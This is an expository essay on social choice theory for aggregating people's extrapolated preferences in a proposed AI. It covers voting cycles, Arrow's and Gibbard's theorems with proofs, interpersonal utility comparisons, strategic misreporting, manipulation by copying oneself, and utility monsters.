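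People's real preferences are not random, and a shared structure can prevent cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that temperature in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have preferences of this kind along the same scale, majority rule gives a ranking without cycles. The middle voter's favourite, here warm porridge, comes top. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues presented evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, so reflection might make cycles less common.

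But Black's result needs a single scale. Suppose Kim, Lee and Max vote on how to divide 100 pounds, each caring only about their own share, and they may also throw money away. Three votes could go like this:

| | Kim | Lee | Max | Who prefers this to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| After vote 1 | 35 | 34 | 0 | Kim and Lee |
| After vote 2 | 0 | 35 | 1 | Lee and Max |
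| After vote 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Kim and Max |

A majority approved every step, and all three people are now much worse off than at the start.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general result of this kind in 1976. He treated outcomes as points in a space with two or more dimensions and assumed that each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. Unless the voters' ideals are balanced around some central point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other.

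This matters a great deal if the outcomes are whole futures. Two futures can differ in wealth, freedom, equality, the treatment of animals and much else, so they are unlikely to fit on a single scale, and there are vastly more than ten of them. A parliament that reaches an absurd outcome can vote again next year, but a choice between whole futures may be hard to reverse. McKelvey's theorem shows that majority preferences may not determine which outcome a group should choose, in which case the order of the votes or something else has to. It does not predict that a group will actually wander from outcome to outcome.

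### Arrow's theorem

Some other way of merging rankings might avoid the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a merging rule should meet and asked which rules meet them all, rather than testing rules one by one.

Let there be a finite number of people and at least three outcomes. Each person ranks the outcomes from best to worst, possibly with ties. A rule turns each list of individual rankings, one per person, into a merged result. These are Arrow's conditions in their now standard form:

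- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible list of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, in which ties may occur.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the merged ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the merged ranking always follows, for every pair of outcomes and whatever the others want.
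- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person ranks x and y the same way round in two lists, the merged rankings for those two lists also rank x and y the same way round.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five. Majority rule meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails because of cycles.

We can prove the theorem by looking at which groups can determine the merged ranking. A group wins x against y if the merged ranking puts x above y whenever all its members strictly prefer x and everyone else strictly prefers y. A group is decisive if, for every pair of outcomes, the merged ranking follows its members' shared strict preference, whatever the others prefer. By weak Pareto, the group of all people is decisive. If a decisive group has only one member, that person is a dictator.

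Step 1 shows that a group which wins even one pair is decisive. Suppose group G wins x against y, and let z be any third outcome. Let the members of G rank the three in the order x, y, z. Let everyone else put y above both x and z, and rank x against z however they like. The merged ranking puts x above y because G wins that pair, and y above z because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, x is above z. By independence, this result doesn't depend on where we placed y, so G gets x above z whenever all its members want it. A similar argument shows that G also wins z against y, if we let its members rank the three in the order z, x, y and everyone else put both z and y above x. Repeating these two moves extends the result to every pair of outcomes.

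Step 2 shows that a decisive group with two or more members always contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts and suppose people have these rankings:

- First part: x, y, z
- Second part: z, x, y
- Everyone else: y, z, x

Both parts prefer x to y, so the merged ranking puts x above y. If it also puts z above y, it follows a preference that only the second part holds, so by Step 1 the second part is decisive. If it does not put z above y, it must put x above z, because x is above y. Only the first part prefers x to z, so in that case the first part is decisive.

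Step 3 starts with the group of all people and applies Step 2 repeatedly. Because the number of people is finite, we eventually reach a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

The rankings in Step 2 form the same cycle as those of Kim, Lee and Max. Any rule that turns such a cycle into a ranking must side with one part of the group over the rest on at least one pair. Under independence, that part of the group then gets its way on every other pair too.

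### One set of preferences or many

Arrow's conditions compare what a rule does with different sets of preferences. One could object that people have only one set of extrapolated preferences, so it shouldn't matter what the rule would have done with another. The economist Ian Little raised a similar objection in 1952. He said that if people's tastes changed, we would need a new merged ranking, but it would not have to resemble the old one in any particular way.

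Arrow's answer was that we choose a rule before we know what people prefer. This seems right for extrapolated preferences, since nobody can yet say what people would want after much more thought. Someone who waited to see the preferences could also pick whichever rule gave the result they liked. These are reasons for a rule to handle many possible lists of preferences, but they do not show that its results for different lists must be linked in the way independence requires.

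In 1976 Robert Parks and, separately, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved versions of the theorem for a single list. They replaced independence with a condition called neutrality, which says that if people's preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, the merged ranking must treat the two pairs the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with neutrality using Peter and Paul, each of whom always wants more money for himself. In one case Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and the question is whether to move some money from Peter to Paul. In the other, Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and the question is the same. Peter opposes the transfer and Paul favors it in both cases, so neutrality does not let us approve of taking from the rich unless we also approve of taking from the poor. Most people would treat the two cases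 differently, and one reason is that money matters more to someone who needs it to eat, which is an interpersonal comparison.

### A less demanding ranking

Social ordering may seem the easiest of Arrow's conditions to relax. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later replied that transitivity keeps a group's choice from depending on the path taken to it, as the choice of Kim, Lee and Max did. But Charles Plott showed in 1973 that, to avoid this dependence, it is enough for "ranked above" to be transitive, even if "tied with" is not.

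This weaker condition blocks Step 2 of the proof. If x is above y, and y ties with z, then x may now also tie with z, so neither part of the group has to win.

In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out which rules this allows. Each gives power to a group of oligarchs, and Arrow's dictator is the case where the group has one member. The rule ranks x above y if all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, and cannot do so if any of them strictly prefers y to x.

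A rule of this kind that treats people alike must make everyone an oligarch. Suppose there are only two people, and one ranks the outcomes A, B, C while the other ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so A ranks above B. They disagree about C, so C ties with both A and B. With eight billion people, everyone would have a veto, as in Greaves and Lederman's result about extended preferences, so nearly all futures would tie. Relaxing the ranking therefore allows rules without a dictator, but the fair ones rarely rank one future above another.

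### Why cardinal utilities alone do not help

A common response to Arrow is that he left out the information that would have solved the problem. His rules use only ordinal information, the order in which each person ranks the outcomes. Utilities derived from gambles are cardinal, so we can also compare the sizes of the gaps between one person's outcomes. Arrow did not use them because he thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). But one could accept this and still want a rule to use the gaps within each person's preferences.

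*The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) called it common knowledge that Arrow's theorem holds only because ordinal preferences are all that count, and claimed that cardinal utility could solve the paradox. It immediately added that cardinal utility in this sense includes some sort of interpersonal comparison. The claim is false without that qualification, which people often leave out.

Hillinger (2004), in *On the possibility of democracy and rational collective choice*, argues that all voting procedures are cardinal, so a theorem about rankings cannot apply to them. He has a point about the theorem as literally stated. If people score each outcome from 0 to 10 and we add the scores, we can compare the totals for A and B without looking at anyone's score for C. But adding the scores still compares voters, by a convention that one voter's point is worth the same as another's.

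Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds for cardinal utilities if they cannot be compared between people. He required the merged ranking to stay the same when we change the zero point or unit of anyone's utility scale. In this version, independence means that the merged ranking of two outcomes may depend only on people's utilities for those two.

We can see why with Person 1 from the first example, whose utilities were 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. If we halve them all and subtract 4, A gets 1 and B gets 0. In the variant where B is at 9.99, multiplying by 100 and subtracting 999 gives the same two numbers. So the rule has to treat someone who clearly prefers A to B in the same way as someone who barely does. The two cases differ in how far up B lies between C and A, but the rule may not use the utilities for C when it ranks A and B. As d’Aspremont and Gevers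 put it in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), we need at least three measurements for a nontrivial comparison of gains.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the general argument. Suppose someone's utilities for x and y are u and v. We can turn them into any two numbers u′ and v′ in the same order by multiplying by (v′ − u′)/(v − u), which is positive, and adding a suitable constant. Since we can do this separately for each person, the two numbers contain no usable information beyond which one is larger. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

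Letting the merged ranking of any three outcomes depend on people's utilities for all three does not weaken independence if there are four or more outcomes, as d'Aspremont and Gevers show with an argument due to Julian Blau. Suppose two lists of utilities agree about A and B but differ about C and D. A third list can match the first on A, B and C, and the second on A, B and D. Under the three-outcome condition, the third list must lead to the same merged ranking of A and B as each of the first two. The first two lists must therefore lead to the same merged ranking of A and B, which is what the original condition requires. The argument also works for groups of four or more outcomes, as long as they leave out at least one outcome.

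The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that an impossibility would also hold when both the individual and the merged preferences take the form of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for continuous rules, roughly those whose result does not jump when what people want changes slightly. They also showed that the conjecture is false without continuity.

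This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum from similar inputs, because Harsanyi's premises apply to one list of preferences at a time and let the weights differ from list to list. If we rescale Person 3's utilities from 0 to 10 to 0 to 200, we must divide Person 3's weight by 20 to keep the same merged ranking. A rule can do this automatically only by measuring the unit against something in Person 3's preferences, such as the distance between the best and worst outcomes. Under independence, it cannot use that distance to rank two other outcomes. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* derives a weighted sum from its own five assumptions and likewise concludes that finding the weights requires interpersonal comparisons.

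### What each kind of comparison permits

We might compare either units or levels of utility between people. Comparing units means asking whether Kim's gain from one outcome to another is larger than Lee's loss, while comparing levels means asking whether Kim is better off than Lee. Even if we can compare units, we may be unable to compare levels, because we may not know how to line up people's zero points. If we can compare only levels, we can say who is worst off, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

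The table below combines results from d'Aspremont and Gevers and from Blackorby and Bossert. It covers rules that produce a ranking for every list of utilities, satisfy independence and at least weak Pareto, and treat people alike. The middle column lists the changes to people's numbers that must not affect the merged ranking.

| What we can compare | Changes that must make no difference | Rules available |
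|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate unit and zero point for each person | None (without equal treatment, dictatorship) |
| Units only | A shared change of unit and a separate zero point for each person | The sum rule |
| Levels only | Any order-preserving change, if it is the same for everyone | Rules that follow a fixed position, such as the worst off; leximin |
| Both | A shared change of unit and a shared change of zero point | The sum rule, fixed-position rules, leximin and some others |

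A fixed-position rule ranks outcomes by the utility of whoever is in a certain place from the top or bottom. The best-known example uses only the utility of the worst-off person. Leximin does the same, but if the worst-off people are equally well off, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on. If Ann gets 100 and Ben gets 1 in one outcome, and both get 2 in another, leximin ranks the second outcome higher, although its total is 4 rather than 101.

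Grades are a familiar kind of level comparison. Suppose an odd number of people grade each outcome as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and we rank the outcomes by their middle grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover grading. The rule is also a fixed-position rule, since it follows the middle person, so it depends on "good" meaning the same thing to everyone. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

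### From common units to the sum rule

d’Aspremont and Gevers proved that if we can compare units but not levels, the sum rule is the only rule that satisfies independence, treats people alike and meets strong Pareto, the condition that Harsanyi needed for positive weights. They adapted the proof from work by the mathematician John Milnor on choice under uncertainty. Independence and Pareto together first imply that only the lists of utilities matter, not which outcomes they belong to. The next part shows that outcomes with equal totals must tie. Here is an example with Kim, Lee and Max, whose utilities are now in a common unit:

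| | Kim | Lee | Max | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| y | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |

Because the rule treats people alike, we can shuffle the numbers within each row. Sorting them from smallest to largest turns x into 2, 6, 10 and leaves y at 5, 6, 7. Each person's zero point is arbitrary, so we can also subtract the same number from a person's utility in both rows. Subtracting 2 in the first column, 6 in the second and 7 in the third leaves 0, 0, 3 for x and 3, 0, 0 for y. One more shuffle makes the rows identical, so x and y tie. Other numbers may take more rounds, but two rows with equal totals always end up identical.

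Now suppose x gives Max 9 instead of 6, for a total of 21. The old version of x ties with y. The new version is better for Max and the same for the others, so by Pareto it ranks above the old version and therefore above y. By the same reasoning, the outcome with the higher total always ranks higher.

The theorem gives everyone a weight of 1, which Harsanyi's theorem could not do. But it assumes that we have already done the hard part, which is writing everyone's utilities in a common unit.

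Critics of the sum rule will probably object that subtracting 2 from one person's utilities and 7 from another's removes any information about who is worse off, so the rule cannot give that person priority. D'Aspremont and Gevers concede that the sum rule's indifference to how utilities are distributed is built into the assumption that we can compare only units. Someone who thinks we can also compare levels has no reason to accept that assumption.

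The sum rule then needs a different defence. Blackorby and Bossert report that with both kinds of comparison and at least three people, four further conditions leave only leximin and rules that always rank a higher total above a lower one. The conditions are equal treatment, strong Pareto, a very weak dislike of inequality, and no influence for people whom the choice does not affect. Replacing the dislike of inequality with continuity leaves only the sum rule.

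Leximin fails continuity because a tiny change in utility can reverse its ranking. It ranks Ann at 100 and Ben at 1 above Ann at 2 and Ben at 1. But if Ben's utility in the first outcome drops to 0.999, leximin ranks the second higher, so Ann loses 98 to spare Ben a loss of 0.001. This seems a good reason to prefer adding if utilities are comparable, though one can reject leximin and still want to give the worse off some extra weight. That is hard even with both kinds of comparison, because, as Roberts (2006) points out, the available rules still cannot reflect a range of concerns about distribution. For example, no rule can give extra weight to everyone below some absolute level of utility, because the shared zero point is still arbitrary.

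### Comparisons from outside, or giving up independence

We therefore have two main ways to get past Arrow's theorem without a dictator, a cycle or a mass of ties. We can take comparisons from some other source, such as Harsanyi's observer, noticeable steps or rough limits on people's weights. Or we can give up independence and use each person's views of other outcomes to judge how much they care about the two in question.

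Borda counting, a voting method named after a contemporary of Condorcet, is an old example of the second option. With four outcomes, each person's favourite gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 1. Suppose one person ranks the outcomes A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. A gets 10 points and B gets 11, so B wins. If the first person moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

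This may be quite sensible, though it can look like a defect. When the first person also ranks B below C and D, we have some evidence that they dislike B more than we thought. How good this evidence is depends on what C and D are. If they are nearly identical to A, ranking B below them is very little evidence.

Arrow gave two main reasons for independence. The first was that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the rest should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But nobody's preferences change in this example, and independence is a condition on what happens when they do. The second was that we cannot observe people's preferences about outcomes that are not available. But independence also applies to available outcomes. In Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 American presidential election, the ranking of Gore and Bush may not depend on how voters felt about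 Nader, even though he was on the ballot and their preferences about him were just as observable. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing the condition "an unfortunate idea" and blames it on the uncritical use of logical positivism in economics.

Arrow's observability argument is even weaker for extrapolated preferences, because anyone who could work out what people would think of A and B after long reflection could presumably also work out what they would think of C. Some also defend independence because rules that violate it tend to reward people for misstating their preferences, but that is a separate question from whether those rules combine honest preferences well.

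Independence therefore seems the best of Arrow's conditions to give up if we have no outside comparisons of people's utilities. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which outcomes are in the outcome set. Range scaling and variance scaling both use the whole set to fix each person's unit, so adding one terrible future that nobody would choose can change how much a person's preference between two good futures counts.

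## 1973 to 1980: Gibbard's theorems and the incentive to misstate preferences

In the example of three people and three outcomes, range scaling from 0 to 1 gives these scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Suppose people report their own scores and the highest total wins. If all three are honest, B wins. But Person 1 likes A better than B, and can make A win by scoring B at 0 instead of 0.8. B's total then drops to 1.7, below A's 2.0. Person 3 would much rather have B but can't prevent this, because raising B's score from 0.9 to 1 only brings its total to 1.8.

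If Person 2 exaggerates in the same way, both ballots show only a favourite, not how much each person cares. The sum rule then picks A, just as majority rule does.

Scaling does prevent a cruder lie, in which Person 1 multiplies all their reported utilities by a million. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that when the sum rule divides goods among people, whoever reports the highest utilities for all the items gets all of them. A fixed range prevents this, but people can still misreport their utilities for the outcomes between their best and worst. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about merging the utility functions of rival moral theories, compares five ways of rescaling and finds that lying can sometimes be advantageous under each of them.

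### A theorem about every procedure without chance

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that a voting procedure in which voters never benefit from voting strategically seemed unlikely to exist. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved them right for all procedures that have at least three possible outcomes, no dictator and no chance. His theorem is about game forms, which are procedures in which each person picks an action, called a strategy, and the strategies together determine the outcome. A strategy could be a ranking, a set of scores or a raised hand.

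A strategy is dominant for someone if, whatever the others do, no other strategy would give that person a result they like more. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences are. A dictator is a person who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem states that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

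If a voting rule is strategy-proof, an honest ballot is a dominant strategy for everyone, so the theorem applies. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the result for voting in 1975, by a different method. Majority rule between two outcomes is an exception, because the only way to lie is to vote for the outcome you like less.

The proof turns a straightforward game form into a rule for ranking outcomes and then uses Arrow's theorem. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, sets out the construction. Let everyone play a dominant strategy for their preferences. To compare outcomes x and y, move both to the top of everyone's ranking, without changing anyone's order between the two, and see which one results. The merged ranking puts that outcome above the other. If we leave ties aside, it meets Arrow's conditions for these reasons:

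- If everyone prefers x to y, x results. Some combination of strategies leads to x, since x is a possible outcome. Starting from there, switch people one at a time to a dominant strategy for their new ranking, which has x at the top. If a switch moved the result away from x, that person would have done better not to switch. The same argument shows that when people disagree about x and y, the result is still one of the two.
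- Only people's preferences between x and y matter. Suppose Person 1 changes their mind about other outcomes, and the result changes from x to y. If Person 1 prefers y, they would have done better to act on the new ranking all along. If they prefer x, they would now do better to go on acting on the old one. Either way, one of the strategies was not dominant.
- There are no cycles. Move three outcomes to the top of everyone's ranking and see which one results. By similar reasoning, that outcome also beats each of the other two when we compare them in pairs. In a cycle, no outcome beats both of the others.

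By Arrow's theorem, the merged ranking has a dictator, and Gibbard showed that this person is also a dictator in the game form.

The theorem does not show that lying usually helps the liar. Person 1 needed a rough idea of how the others would vote to know that the lie would help. If Person 2 had scored the outcomes 0, 0.8 and 1, the same lie would have made C win, which is Person 1's worst outcome. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons people might not exploit a rule that rewards lying.

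### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, turned to rules that use lotteries. Each person ranks the outcomes without ties, and the ballots determine a probability for every outcome. Such a rule is strategy-proof if nobody can raise their expected utility with a false ranking, whichever utility function lies behind their true one. He gave these examples:

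- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose the outcome it ranks first.
- Put the names of the outcomes in a hat, draw two, and choose between them by majority vote.

Under the first rule, random dictatorship with equal chances, your ballot matters only if it is drawn, so you do best to name your favourite. Under the second, your ballot helps to decide between two outcomes, so you can only lose by ranking the worse one higher. Gibbard called these rules unattractive and then proved that all strategy-proof rules are much like them. Each is a lottery over simpler rules that either depend on one person's ballot alone or limit the result to a fixed pair of outcomes.

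To see why so few rules are strategy-proof, suppose Person 1 could make C less likely by ranking B above A. If they hated C and barely distinguished between A and B, they would rank B above A even if they preferred A. A strategy-proof rule must therefore keep the chance of C the same however people order A and B above it. Similar restrictions apply to every group of top outcomes, and together they rule out nearly all rules.

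Drawing two outcomes may produce B and C even if everyone ranks A first. To prevent this, we can require that an outcome has no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other outcome to it. With at least three outcomes, only random dictatorship then remains, though some people may be more likely than others to be drawn.

In our example, an equal draw gives A a chance of two thirds, C one third and B none. The draw is worth about 0.67 to Persons 1 and 2 and 0.33 to Person 3. Choosing B for certain is worth 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, so all three people would rather have B. Gibbard proved more generally that if we require that no other lottery is ever better for everyone, the only strategy-proof rules left are those in which one fixed person always gets their way.

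### Asking for scores as well

The draw passed over B because it depended only on favourites. A rule that uses utilities can still reward lying. Suppose we give each outcome a chance in proportion to its total score, which is about 36% for A, 45% for B and 18% for C. Person 1 values this lottery at 0.727, but can raise that value to 0.730 by scoring B at 1 instead of 0.8, because C becomes less likely. The gain is tiny, but it means the rule is not strategy-proof, and the lie that helps is now the opposite of the one that helped before.

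Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that random dictatorships remain the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity, even when people report utilities instead of rankings. Unanimity means that if everyone has the same favourite, the rule chooses it for certain. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) gave a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They assume that there are at least three outcomes, and that each person has a single favourite and reports a utility function that runs from 0 to 1. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for lotteries that may select a set of outcomes instead of one.

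The proof by Dutta and colleagues starts with two people, one of whom is almost indifferent between her own favourite and the other person's. She can get the other person's favourite for certain by claiming to share it. To remove her incentive to lie, the rule must put almost all the probability on those two outcomes when she reports truthfully. The rest of the proof shows that the split between them cannot depend on anything else people report.

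Dutta and colleagues describe how bad the result can be. A thousand people each have a different favourite out of 1,001 outcomes, and all of them rank the one remaining outcome second. Random dictatorship never chooses this compromise. If everyone values their favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.99 and other people's favourites at almost nothing, random dictatorship is worth about 0.001 to each of them. No strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity can do better.

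Their paper also contains an exception for cases where any two outcomes that a person values differently must differ in value by at least some minimum amount. Other strategy-proof rules then exist, but as the minimum shrinks towards zero, they converge to random dictatorship wherever they converge at all. People who had reflected for a very long time might distinguish outcomes that now seem equal to them, so extrapolation would probably make this exception less useful.

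### Payments

Economists often avoid these theorems by introducing payments. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves described a method in which people state how much each outcome is worth to them in money. The outcome with the highest total is chosen, and each person pays an amount equal to any loss their report causes the others.

Suppose one point in our table is worth 100 pounds to everyone. If Person 1 is honest, B wins. B would also have won without Person 1, so Person 1 pays nothing. If Person 1 claims that B is worthless, A wins, and the other two together get 100 pounds' worth instead of 170. Person 1 then has to pay the 70-pound difference for an improvement worth 20 pounds, and ends up 50 pounds worse off than by being honest.

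This escapes the theorems because it assumes that everyone values money in the same simple way, whichever outcome they get. It also uses money as the common unit, so Robbins's objection applies again. If Person 3 were rich enough to pay twenty times as much for everything, C would win, though Person 3 might care no more about it than before. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value under every moral theory, but concedes that this could give absurd answers for theories in which dollars don't matter. The same problem would arise with people who hardly care about money. And if the outcomes are whole futures, money may not exist in some of them.

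### Narrower kinds of preference

Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems allow people to have almost any preferences. When preferences lie along one scale, like those of the three bears, choosing the middle favourite is strategy-proof. Papa gains nothing by asking for boiling porridge, because the middle favourite stays the same. Asking for cold porridge can only move the result away from what he wants.

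This does not carry over to outcomes that differ in more than one way. Dutta and colleagues report an earlier result about points in a space of two or more dimensions. If each person has one favourite point and well-behaved preferences around it, random dictatorship is again the only strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, tried a different restriction, preventing lying only by people with certain utility functions. One of his rules chooses an outcome for certain if all but k people rank it first, and otherwise picks one person at random and chooses their favourite. Suppose k is 1 and three people each have a different favourite. Person 1 values A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0 as before, so the draw is worth 0.6 to them. By naming B as their favourite, they can get B for certain, which is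 worth 0.8. If they valued B at 0.5 or less, they would have no reason to lie.

In general, people cannot gain by misstating their preferences under this rule if they value their second choice at no more than 1/(k + 1). To overrule up to 1% of eight billion people, k would have to be 80 million, and hardly anyone's second choice would be that much worse than their first. Under another of Lederer's rules, the required gap between first and second choice does not depend on the number of people, but it can grow with the number of outcomes.

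He also proved that, under two conditions, no such rule can guarantee any outcome a chance much larger than the share of people who rank it first. The conditions are that some people may be almost indifferent between their two favourite outcomes, and that the rule must never choose an outcome if everyone prefers the same alternative. Restricting preferences therefore helps least when people have good second choices, which is when a compromise like B is most attractive.

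### Reading preferences instead of asking

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine would work out what people would want from facts about their minds, without asking them to vote. If those facts are fixed and the machine gets them right, nobody can change the result by misstating their preferences. Person 1 values B at 0.8 whether or not they like the consequences, and B wins. The sum rule would still not be strategy-proof, but this would mean only that the result would have been different if Person 1 had different values, which is no objection to the rule. The argument seems right, and it removes the main reason to put up with random dictatorship, which some later proposals use only as a fallback point for bargaining.

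It works only if the machine uses people's preferences and not their answers. Suppose it simulated an improved Person 1 and asked for a score for B. The simulated person would know the rule and the other scores, and might well answer 0. Vlek gives three reasons for not exploiting a rule: ignorance, stupidity and integrity. Extrapolation would remove the first two and leave only integrity. Today's language models learn from what people say they prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists how expressed judgements relate to actual preferences as an open question.

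The extrapolation itself adds a difficulty, because Arbital describes the improved people as having "better self-control or self-modification ability". An improved Person 1 could see that A would win if they changed themselves to truly value B at 0, a gain from 0.8 to 1 by their existing preferences. Even a perfectly accurate reading of their mind would then show B at 0. To prevent this, the extrapolation would have to let people revise their wants for other reasons while making them ignore how each revision affects the final result.

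### Changing people before the reading

People who knew that their preferences would be read could change them beforehand to influence the result. Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers this case because it applies to actions of any kind. Suppose people could adopt any preferences they liked, without effort or other drawbacks. Each person's strategy would be the preferences they adopted, and they would judge the result by their original ones. If the rule does not use chance, has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, someone would sometimes do better by changing their preferences.

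Really changing oneself is slow and unpleasant, and one person in eight billion could hardly expect to affect the result, since a single score can change by at most 1, which matters only if the two leading outcomes are nearly tied. Organized groups have a much stronger incentive. A government that controls the schools could change what a hundred million children grow up to want, and parents have some of this power on a small scale. Extrapolation would undo part of this influence. Children whose teachers told them that B was poisonous would drop the belief once they knew more, but a loyalty or taste from childhood might survive any amount of information.

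It may be easier to change the list of people whose wants count. In Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story about coherent extrapolated volition, Dr. Evil learns that in a week his rivals will start a machine that gives every human equal weight. He scans his brain and makes a trillion copies, which leaves everyone else with less than 1% of the weight. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that the machine will not treat them as one person.

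None of the rules in this section would stop Dr. Evil from gaining influence by copying himself. Range scaling gives every copy the same range as a real person. Random dictatorship protects against false preferences but not against additional people, so it would draw Dr. Evil or one of his copies more than 99% of the time.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the machine starts out, and argued that its programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But equal votes still give people a motive to copy themselves. In the comments on the story, one reader suggested counting all possible humans instead of actual ones, so that copying would gain nothing. Dai replied that someone would first have to define a human mind. If the programmers choose a typical mind as the standard, they can get whatever result they want, and if they use the average of existing people,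 Dr. Evil's copies determine the average.

A cut-off date seems more promising. If the machine counts only people who were alive before anyone had heard of the plan, making copies or having large families is useless. Killing opponents would still work, unless the machine could reconstruct what those who had since died would have wanted. A commenter objects that the populations of 2000 and 1900 also reflect which groups had grown at the expense of others, so any date looks arbitrary. An early date may well be unfair, but people in 1900 did not have children to influence the machine, so it can still remove that incentive.

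A date for the list does not protect people's preferences, since the machine would still read the minds people have by then. Another commenter proposes ignoring any change in numbers that someone made on purpose, much as the law may stop a murderer from inheriting from the victim. Extending this to preferences would require the machine to judge motives as well as wants. Some parents would bring up their children in the family religion because a reading was coming, and others would have done so anyway. The children might have identical preferences, but the machine would discount the preferences of those whose parents had acted because of the reading.

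## 1974 onward: Utility monsters and oppressive majorities

Honest preferences can lead to alarming results too. Suppose Ann, Ben and a being called Mo are to share six bags of rice, and their utilities are already in a common unit. Ann and Ben each gain 10 from a first bag, 6 from a second, 3 from a third, and nothing from any more. Mo gains 16 from a first bag, 15 from a second, and one less from each further bag, down to 11 from a sixth. Even a sixth bag is worth more to Mo than a first bag is to Ann or Ben, so under the sum rule Mo gets all the rice. The total is then 81, compared with 63 if everyone gets two bags.

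*Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, uses a larger version of this case against utilitarianism. A "utility monster" gains enormously more from every sacrifice than the rest of us lose, so maximizing total utility seems to require sacrificing all of us to it. Nozick was discussing animals, and he thought people might be utility monsters relative to them. If we gain a great deal from every animal we kill, a morality that protects only people from sacrifice lets us kill nearly all the animals.

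Nozick added that maximizing average utility allows a person to kill everyone else if this would make him ecstatic. Suppose ten people each have a utility of 5, and one of them could raise his own to 8 by killing the others. The average among survivors would rise from 5 to 8. If the average is instead taken over a fixed list of people, the nine victims still count. If each gives being killed a utility of 0, the average falls to 0.8. Using a fixed list therefore rules out this killing, but it still gives Mo all the rice.

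### Can there be a utility monster?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that we can imagine a utility monster. If billions of people were starving, a tiny part of the monster's wealth would relieve a vast amount of misery. For the monster to have the better claim to that wealth, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the best life we know of.

Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, shares this doubt about happiness. Extra years of good life don't seem to add up without limit, since it would be foolish to trade fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death. But he thinks suffering can add up without limit. He imagines a being called NUM who cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Each unit of some unowned resource could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or NUM a year of torture. Chappell thinks, plausibly,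 that NUM should get all of it. He finds it less obvious that people should also give up what they already have for NUM, even their lives, but he considers that view defensible.

The rice example shows why a monster need not be happy. If we subtract 100 from all of Mo's utilities, Mo starts at −100 and reaches only −19 with all six bags. The sum rule still gives Mo every bag, because it depends only on gains and losses. Parfit's point about size still applies to the gains, since a monster would have to gain an enormous amount to outweigh the ruin of eight billion people, wherever it started.

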